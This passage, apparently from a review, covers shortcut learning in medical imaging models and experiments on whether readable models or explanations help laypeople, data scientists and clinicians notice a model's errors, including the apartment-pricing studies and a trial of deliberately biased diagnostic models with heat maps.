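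A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 in the same way at both places, a network that relies on it will pass the test.

Some shortcuts result from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs better in X-rays with drains (AUC 0.940) than in those without (0.770), although the diagnosis is least useful for patients who already have a drain.

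### How common shortcuts are in recent models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 keep finding signs of shortcuts. These studies test research models and publicly available ones, so they don't show what share of the products in hospitals have the problem.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, blacked out parts of chest X-rays from a Spanish dataset of 93,203 images. Networks trained on whole X-rays detected all five conditions studied better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the edge of the blacked-out area still shows the shape of the lungs, and some signs of disease lie outside them. But hiding a full rectangle around the lungs removes the outline, and networks trained on such images still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only the patient's year of birth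 and sex and the direction of the X-ray.

Not every dataset contains such shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of the eye, hiding the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of glaucoma. The networks then did little better than chance.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and used an image generator to add diseases to real X-rays. Radiologists judged about 93% of the edited images realistic. When the researchers tested four existing models on these images, adding one disease changed every model's predictions for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs could change the predicted chance of a hernia. A model called Ark+ relied on shortcuts the least, yet adding a lung mass to a healthy X-ray raised its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentiles.

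Part of this effect may be legitimate. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images for most of the other conditions, even though the researchers had not asked for one. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images would have been right. This does not explain why the predictions for hernia changed.

The evidence about chest drains in newer models is less clear. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, which learned from both X-rays and medical reports, and found an AUC for collapsed lungs of 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without. They also saw signs of a shortcut in how the model's confidence developed from layer to layer. But three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible.

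Models that answer written questions about images can also rely on the text instead of the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that was not given the X-rays scored 55.3%, better than two of the systems that were, one of which answered "yes" to every question.

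Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was the opposite. The four systems that used the image still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were wrong for the new X-ray. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight systems had publicly available weights, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

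Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found something similar in six collections of medical exam questions with images. A group of models averaged 62.6% with the images and 54.0% without them. Question text often contains real clinical information, so a good score without the image does not prove that the models used a shortcut. But in 306 questions the correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when the researchers edited the options to remove that difference.

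### Patterns that experts cannot see

A radiologist can recognise a drain or a metal token once someone points it out, but other patterns are invisible even to experts who know they are there. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, including those from hospitals that had not supplied training data. Radiologists generally believe it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from such images.

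The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. Removing bone-density information made little difference. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They could also still predict it from X-rays filtered until no anatomy was recognisable to a person.

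A heat map would not help much here, because no single part of the image contains the cue. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at or above 0.67.

The study does not show that networks trained to detect disease use race to do so. They might if race and diagnosis are related in the training data, for example because one group has had less access to care. A radiologist reviewing such a network would not think to look for this and could not confirm it by eye.

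It is also unclear how far the result extends to other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well, and the race predictions did not carry over well to another institution. The researchers concluded that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between groups. If so, an expert who knew those characteristics could at least check for them.

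*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the problem extends beyond images. A GAM shows a separate curve for each vital sign, and each curve might look medically reasonable even if the curves together carried information about race.

### Which patterns a reader could find and question

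An expert can catch a bad pattern by reading a model only if the model shows the pattern and the expert has a reason to object to it. The table applies these two conditions to the patterns described above.

| Source of the pattern | Would a readable model display it? | Would a clinician have grounds to object? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment reverses a known risk | Yes | Yes, from medical knowledge |
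| Treatment weakens a known risk without reversing it | Yes, but it looks normal | Rarely |
| Treatment starts at a threshold | Yes, if its curves can bend sharply | Often, especially if the clinician knows the threshold |
| Missing values stored as zero | Yes, often at an impossible value | Yes, if the clinician knows or suspects the coding |
| Timing of tests | Only if timing or missing tests are among the inputs | Only by thinking about the intended use |
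| A visible object in an image, such as a drain | No, though a heat map may point to it | Yes, once someone has pointed it out |
| A cue spread across an image, such as race | No | No, because there is nothing visible to judge |

The asthma case belongs in the first row, where both conditions hold. In the other rows, the answer often depends on the type of readable model. Logistic regression normally fits a straight line for each measurement, so it would not show the hump for creatinine, although treatment would still distort the slope. Caruana and colleagues found that GAMs with smooth curves also left out details that their GA2M showed. Smoother graphs are easier to read, but smoothing can remove the cliffs and humps that would have shown an expert a treatment threshold.

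The readable models used for hospital records, such as generalized additive models (GAMs), need inputs with a fixed meaning, like age or sodium level. A pixel's meaning changes from one X-ray to the next, so developers could first have a neural network measure named features, such as heart size, and feed these into a GAM. But the network could use a shortcut to measure them, and the GAM's graphs would not show it.

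Test timing poses a different problem. If a GAM included the hour of each blood test, its curve would show risk rising during the night. The curve would be accurate and easy to explain, and a doctor would probably find it sensible, since patients who need tests at 4 a.m. are often sicker. To object, the doctor would have to realise that the model relied on a colleague's decision to order the test, which might not yet have been made when the hospital needed the prediction.

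## Whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can see how it works

The argument for transparency assumes that people are more likely to notice a model's mistakes if they can read the model. Researchers have run trials with clinicians, but one of the most direct tests used lay people and apartment prices, a subject most adults know something about.

### Four experiments on apartment prices

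Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of about 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they put their hypotheses on record before collecting any data.

Participants used a linear regression model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

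The groups differed only in the model they saw. The model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and it either displayed its weights and arithmetic or gave only a price. This made four groups, and the first two experiments added a fifth with no model. The researchers adjusted the models and chose the apartments so that, after rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two models predicted the same price for every apartment except one. Any difference in the groups' behavior therefore had to come from how the model looked rather than how good its predictions were.

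### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The two-input model was short enough to remember:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula explained 82% of the variation in prices and worked well for many ordinary layouts. For a practice apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet, it gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000, close to the actual sale price of $849,000.

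The most important test case was an apartment that the researchers made up, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw this prediction rounded to $1.5 million. The formula would price the same one-bedroom apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The weight is probably so large because apartments with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms too, but the formula has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The eight-input model had the same fault and predicted $1,475,960, which participants also saw rounded to $1.5 million.

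The made-up apartment has no sale price to compare with the estimates, but the test also included a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that $1.5 million is much too high for the made-up apartment and that a lower estimate is better.

### Results of the first two experiments

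The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally made their own estimate. The two odd apartments always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

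The table gives average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
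| Eight inputs, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the model's two weights were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had learned something about how it worked. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-input model and hidden weights followed theirs. Having a model reduced the average error by at least $83,000, and participants would have done even better by copying its predictions.

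Copying the model's $1.5 million estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was a mistake, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to that estimate than people who could not. The average estimates of the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The researchers had expected people who could see the weights to be better at correcting the model's mistake, although their registered hypothesis allowed for either result.

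The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less clear. Seeing the model's weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from its prediction, but people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the price. The group without a model made the smallest errors.

In the second experiment, 750 new participants did the same task with prices divided by ten, in case New York's unfamiliar prices had confused people. This time Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted in advance that visible weights would make people worse at correcting the model, and the results for the three-bathroom apartment confirmed this. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights had reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who used the eight-input model with its weights hidden. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ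 significantly between these groups.

### Guessing first, and a warning

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the order of the task. About 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their own first estimate next to the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate.

This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a suggestion:

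weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward a model's prediction, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. This measure did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model. Labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" instead of "Model" also made no difference.

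On the unusual apartments, showing people the model's weights no longer did detectable harm. The groups' results were almost indistinguishable on the three-bathroom apartment (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say this was because people who saw the weights corrected the model better than in the earlier experiments.

The researchers collected all the first estimates before showing anyone a model because of what had happened in a pilot. Pilot participants made a first estimate, saw the model and revised the estimate before going on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two weights soon began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently picked up the figure of $350,000 per bathroom and started to use it themselves. A user who has absorbed a model's rule will tend to make the same mistakes as the model, and so is less useful as a check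 on it. This drawback comes from the model being easy to remember and has little to do with how it is displayed on the screen.

The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input model. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. When half of the participants saw the odd apartments, the researchers also warned them in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. A second made-up apartment was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model priced it at $1,140,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.1 million.

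| Apartment and message | Model's price | Average estimate, visible weights | Average estimate, hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.5 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

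Without the warning, people who saw the weights took about $70,000 off the model's price for each apartment, and people who did not see them took off about $180,000. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one.

Even with the warning, people were not very good at the task. Their average estimate for the larger apartment was $1.27 million, only $230,000 below a price that included $700,000 for the extra bathrooms. A warning like this also works only if a person or another piece of software has recognised the case as unusual. That may be feasible for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but a warning would not have helped with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, because a pneumonia patient with asthma is not unusual.

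### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing a model's weights might keep people from noticing its mistakes. One is information overload, in which the weights and sums take up so much attention that people don't notice the apartment's odd layout.

The other is anchoring, people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who knew the weights guessed accurately, so they were looking at a number close to $1.5 million. Those who did not know the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, which gave them a better starting point for their own estimate. In the third experiment, people instead saw their own earlier estimate, which no model had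 influenced.

The fourth experiment removed the guess, and the gap remained. The effect therefore does not require anchoring on the guess, although such anchoring may have made the gap larger in the first two experiments. Participants could also anchor on the model's price, but they all saw the same price, so this alone would not explain why the groups differed.

The evidence for overload is more indirect. A warning about the layout helped most where there was most to distract people, as we would expect if they had overlooked it. But the warning also told people what was wrong and asked them to use that information, so it could have worked just as well on someone who had noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price anyway. A line that reads "three bathrooms, $1,050,000" looks like a reason for a high price, which people who see only the total don't have. The researchers recorded estimates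 and confidence but did not track where participants looked or ask them to think aloud, so the data cannot show whether people missed the problem or noticed it and dismissed it.

The comparison between two and eight inputs also doesn't quite fit the overload account, which implies that eight visible weights should hide the odd layout better than two. In the first experiment, the number of inputs had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. The researchers point instead to the ordinary apartments, where people who saw eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors. The researchers had not originally planned these comparisons, and the extra error was small, at most $16,000 on apartments that cost $1.2 million on average.

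People may also have strayed from the eight-input model because one of its weights looked wrong. The weight on the total number of rooms was negative, so an extra room lowered the predicted price when everything else stayed the same. This happened because the total number of rooms was correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that some participants took the negative weight for a mistake. If they did, an unexpected pattern led them to distrust a model they would have done better to follow.

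### Unusual apartments and unexpected patterns

These experiments are large and well controlled, but narrow. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful answers. The experiments tested only one kind of model, and each participant saw only two odd apartments. The second and fourth experiments replicated the main finding, but the same team ran them and used the same three-bathroom apartment.

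The participants also checked cases one at a time. Nobody asked them whether $350,000 was a sensible amount to add for each bathroom, a question that someone reviewing the whole model would consider.

The researchers did look at the model in that way. They saw from the weights that it would price extra bathrooms far too high, and they used this to design the test apartments. They say the same analysis would have been more difficult with a black box. Seeing the formula made lay users worse at correcting a single price, but it let the developers easily predict where the model would fail. This is only one example, and the developers knew the model unusually well, but it is a good reason not to treat the apartment results as evidence against model review.

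### The same model as a score and as a rule

Following a wrong prediction can be reasonable. For example, a person who knows little about New York property may be right to rely on a model that is usually accurate, even when it turns out to be wrong. To call this overreliance, researchers need to know what the person believed beforehand and what decision would have been reasonable given the information available.

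In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared the decisions people made with a black box and with an interpretable model. They controlled for prior beliefs and measured the decisions against a standard of rational behaviour. Interpretable models could still lead to overreliance, and the amount varied between models that most people would consider equally easy to interpret.

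In a companion experiment, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, presented one model in two forms. One was a score function, which adds up points. The other was a logical rule in disjunctive normal form, a list of combinations of conditions, any one of which is enough. To take an invented example, a model that flags patients with at least two of three symptoms could appear as a score:

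fever 1 point, cough 1 point, chest pain 1 point; flag at 2 points

It could also appear as a logical rule:

flag if (fever and cough) or (fever and chest pain) or (cough and chest pain)

The score function and the logical rule give the same result for every patient, but people in the experiment relied more on the score function and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score function's whole-number weights with decimals, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the logical rule.

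This may help explain the apartment results. A linear regression is a kind of score function, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had rounded the weights in theirs to make them easier to read. People may have followed the model too closely because it looked simple. That would be almost the opposite of information overload, since people in the companion experiment relied less on the more complicated score. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right for the apartments, but both cast doubt on the idea that making a model easier to read always makes it easier to check.

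### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Research with data scientists comes closer to model review, because the fault is in the model rather than in an unusual case. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model with known problems. The model predicted which Americans had earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six of the data scientists had a GAM with its graphs, and five had a black box with explanations from SHAP, a post hoc method based on Shapley values.

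The researchers had interviewed other data scientists about common problems in their work and built six of these into the task. To simulate missing data, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average in the dataset, because data scientists often fill gaps with the average. As a result, the predicted chance of a high income rose sharply at exactly 38. The hospital database that stored missing heart rates as zero had the same sort of fault.

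The researchers asked every participant directly about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to do more tests as a success. Only four of the eleven succeeded. The other problems varied a lot in difficulty. Ten participants discussed whether a model from 1994 would still work on current data, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same job category under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

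Some participants saw the pattern but did not treat it as a possible error. One participant with the GAM described the spike at 38 accurately and said that the reason was unclear, but then decided that it made sense because the graph showed it so clearly. Another ran extra tests on the data, found the same pattern and took this as confirmation that nothing was wrong. But the model had learned from the same data, so the tests would be expected to match it even if the data were faulty.

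Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same models. About half saw the real graphs, and the rest saw graphs with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People using GAMs read the graphs more accurately than people using SHAP and found the work less demanding. The altered graphs reduced people's confidence that the model was reasonable, and those using GAMs became more sceptical than those using SHAP.

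These results favour readable models, but the doubts had little effect on what people said they would do. Few participants wrote down any suspicion about the data, the model or the explanations, though one asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Around two thirds rated the model's readiness for use favourably, and the false graphs made no significant difference to these ratings.

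The 2020 study had no group without interpretability tools, so it could not show whether the graphs had helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a version of the same income data, again with the false ages of 38, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Some participants received ready-made graphs from a GAM or SHAP, and others had an interactive dashboard. A control group of 25 had an ordinary programming notebook with a few hints and links, and had to produce any graphs themselves.

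| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| GAM graphs | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP graphs | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's What-If Tool | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

The researchers attribute the difference to satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Many wrong answers looked obvious from the graphs. Experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to satisfice. Less confident participants tended to give more correct answers, as did those who thought the data contained errors, although these correlations were modest (about 0.25 to 0.30).

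The experiment mainly compares graphs that people received with graphs that they had to make themselves. Members of the control group could draw graphs too, and they wrote code and read the documentation far more often than the others. The results therefore don't show that practitioners understand a model better when they know less about it. The control group also used a different black-box model. And the researchers wrote some of the wrong answers to match common assumptions about income, so a different set of questions might have produced a smaller gap.

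### When the bad pattern is in plain view

In other experiments, people did reject a bad model once they could see what it used. The black box in *How do I fool you?* (2019) relied partly on race and gender. Only 9.1% of participants who saw how it actually worked said they trusted it, and only 10% of those who saw an explanation that listed race and gender did. Two other explanations left out both inputs. Of the people who saw one of these, 70% trusted the model. The other mentioned two inputs that participants wanted the model to use, and 88% of the people who saw it trusted the model.

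This is strong evidence that seeing a model's inputs can matter a great deal, but the task was fairly easy, much like the asthma rule. Most people already have a firm opinion about the use of race and gender, so participants did not have to work out that it might be a problem. The experiment also measured trust with a yes-or-no question, so it does not show whether people would have overruled the model's decisions.

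People also notice when a medical tool contradicts what they already believe. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) describes users who lost trust in a tool that estimates disease risk when its output did not match their expectations. One expected the risk to fall as weight fell, and became sceptical when the risk rose instead. That kind of reaction could expose a pattern like the one for asthma. But participants often compared the output with what they thought should happen, so they would presumably also have distrusted a true relationship that surprised them.

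The opposite problem arises when the screen shows a lot of accurate information but leaves out the bad pattern. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, this rule is 93.7% accurate. Predicting that everyone passes would be 94.8% accurate.

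The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and decided who would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

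People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least information did. In the least-information group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Only three people in the study came close to identifying what drove the predictions, and nobody got it fully right.

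Correll and colleagues did not test an interpretable model, since no group saw the rule. If participants had seen it, most would probably have rejected it, as people did in *How do I fool you?* The study does suggest that irrelevant detail makes people less alert. This is a concern for readable models too, because a GAM with one dangerous graph among dozens of sensible ones also surrounds a bad pattern with a lot of accurate information.

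### Predicting a model without understanding it

Participants in the apartment experiments who saw two weights could predict the model's output well. But people can sometimes predict a system correctly while being wrong about how it works, so accurate predictions don't prove that the participants understood the model.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people notice a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They used 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. Each line contained a short stretch with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of about the same size. A heat map over the line marked the part that determined the class. To classify a line, participants had to see whether it went up or down in the marked part. The lines had no real-world meaning,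 so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

The researchers gave one group a heat map that marked the right area. For the other groups, they shifted the marked area so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right one. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

| Overlap with the right area | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
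|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the 100% and 85% levels was too uncertain to interpret. Accuracy was clearly lower at the 70% and 55% levels, where nobody predicted more than three quarters of the answers correctly.

The results for the perfect heat map are the most relevant to the argument for transparency. Even with that heat map, some people did very well while others stayed close to chance, and fewer than a third could describe the pattern the AI was using. Some participants predicted its answers accurately but described the wrong pattern. In a hospital, such a person might appear to understand a model without knowing that it relied on a shortcut.

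People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of the explanations matched how well they could predict the AI only when the heat map was fully correct. When the heat map was misleading, people's sense that they understood the AI was only weakly related to whether they could predict it.

People might have done better with a short formula than with a heat map, because the formula would have shown them the rule directly. The task was also harder than many real ones because it involved no familiar subject matter, whereas a doctor who sees a heat map over a chest X-ray knows what a lung should look like.

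### Whether checking is worth the effort

Most of these experiments gave people little reason to be careful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether an explanation is worth engaging with, so overreliance is not simply a fixed weakness of human thinking. They found situations in which explanations made people less likely to follow a wrong answer. According to Kaur and colleagues, participants solved mazes with help from an AI, and the researchers varied the pay for good performance and the difficulty of the explanations.

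This account fits several of the failures. In the apartment experiments, a participant who worked through the arithmetic earned the same as one who accepted the model's price. In the 2024 experiment with practitioners, everyone received the same gift card, and people with ready-made graphs finished much faster. Paying for accuracy might have improved the results in both, although Kaur and colleagues think the payments would have to be large to affect professionals with full-time jobs.

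Incentives probably don't explain everything. Participants in every group of each apartment experiment received flat pay, so pay cannot explain the difference between the groups with visible and hidden weights. Extra effort also helps only if the display contains something that would reveal the mistake. Participants in the bar-exam study could have found the rule only by comparing the eight predictions with the candidates' race and gender, however carefully they read the charts.

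## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions

Participants in the apartment experiments knew little about New York property and lost nothing by giving a bad estimate. Clinicians might do better because they can compare a prediction with what they learned over years of training. Most experiments with clinicians study how they check predictions for individual cases, not how they review a model as a whole.

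### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Wrong advice can persuade even specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

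A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with doctors whose consultations the AI analysed without showing them its suggestion. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Doctors who did not see it still gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40.4%), presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The difference of 16.5 percentage points is a better measure of overreliance than the 56.9%, though it may be due to chance (p = 0.09).

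Clinicians may also accept advice they have doubts about. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and relied mostly on their own judgement.

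### A trial with deliberately biased models

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration encourages developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians catch errors this way. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep blood oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels.

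Each clinician was to read nine case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. The first two cases had no prediction and served as a baseline. The next six had predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heat maps over the X-rays.

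The trial's registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, of which each clinician saw one:

- The pneumonia model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
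- The COPD model always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

For the other two diagnoses, the clinicians saw standard predictions.

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant areas. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map for a patient without pneumonia that highlights features outside the lungs, such as the bones, which become less dense with age. The model behind this map had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

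Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

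The Hospitalist reports that the biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases patients did not have. This makes sense because the biased models could err only by predicting a disease that was absent.

### What the confidence interval rules out

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect". This is a little too strong, because the data are compatible with heat maps making the harm slightly worse or preventing more than half of it. The heat maps did not fully undo the harm, since clinicians who saw them were still at least 4.9 points below their baseline.

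Heat maps added 1.5 points with the standard model, close to the 2.3 points they added with the biased models. If clinicians had used the maps to tell good predictions from bad ones, the maps should have helped much more when they highlighted the wrong part of the body.

A biased model may still improve accuracy on average. If the changes in the table are exactly right, a model with heat maps improves average accuracy as long as fewer than about 33% of patients get biased predictions. Without heat maps, the limit is about 20%. But even if average accuracy improved, patients over 80 would bear all the harm from the biased pneumonia model.

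The clinicians may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggest that clinicians may need training with explanations, and that text might work better than images. The participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. They also answered a survey about patients they could not examine, so their accuracy could be different on a ward. An editorial accompanying the trial warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

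The trial measured diagnoses, so it does not show whether clinicians failed to notice the highlighted bones or noticed them and accepted the prediction anyway. To tell which happened, researchers need to know where clinicians look.

### Where intensive care doctors looked

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded the eye movements of 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. In each of six scenarios, the doctor examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription.

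The AI was fictitious. It gave safe advice for four of the patients and recommended extreme overdoses or underdoses for the other two. The explanations described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how changing the dose would affect the risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past cases had most influenced the AI.

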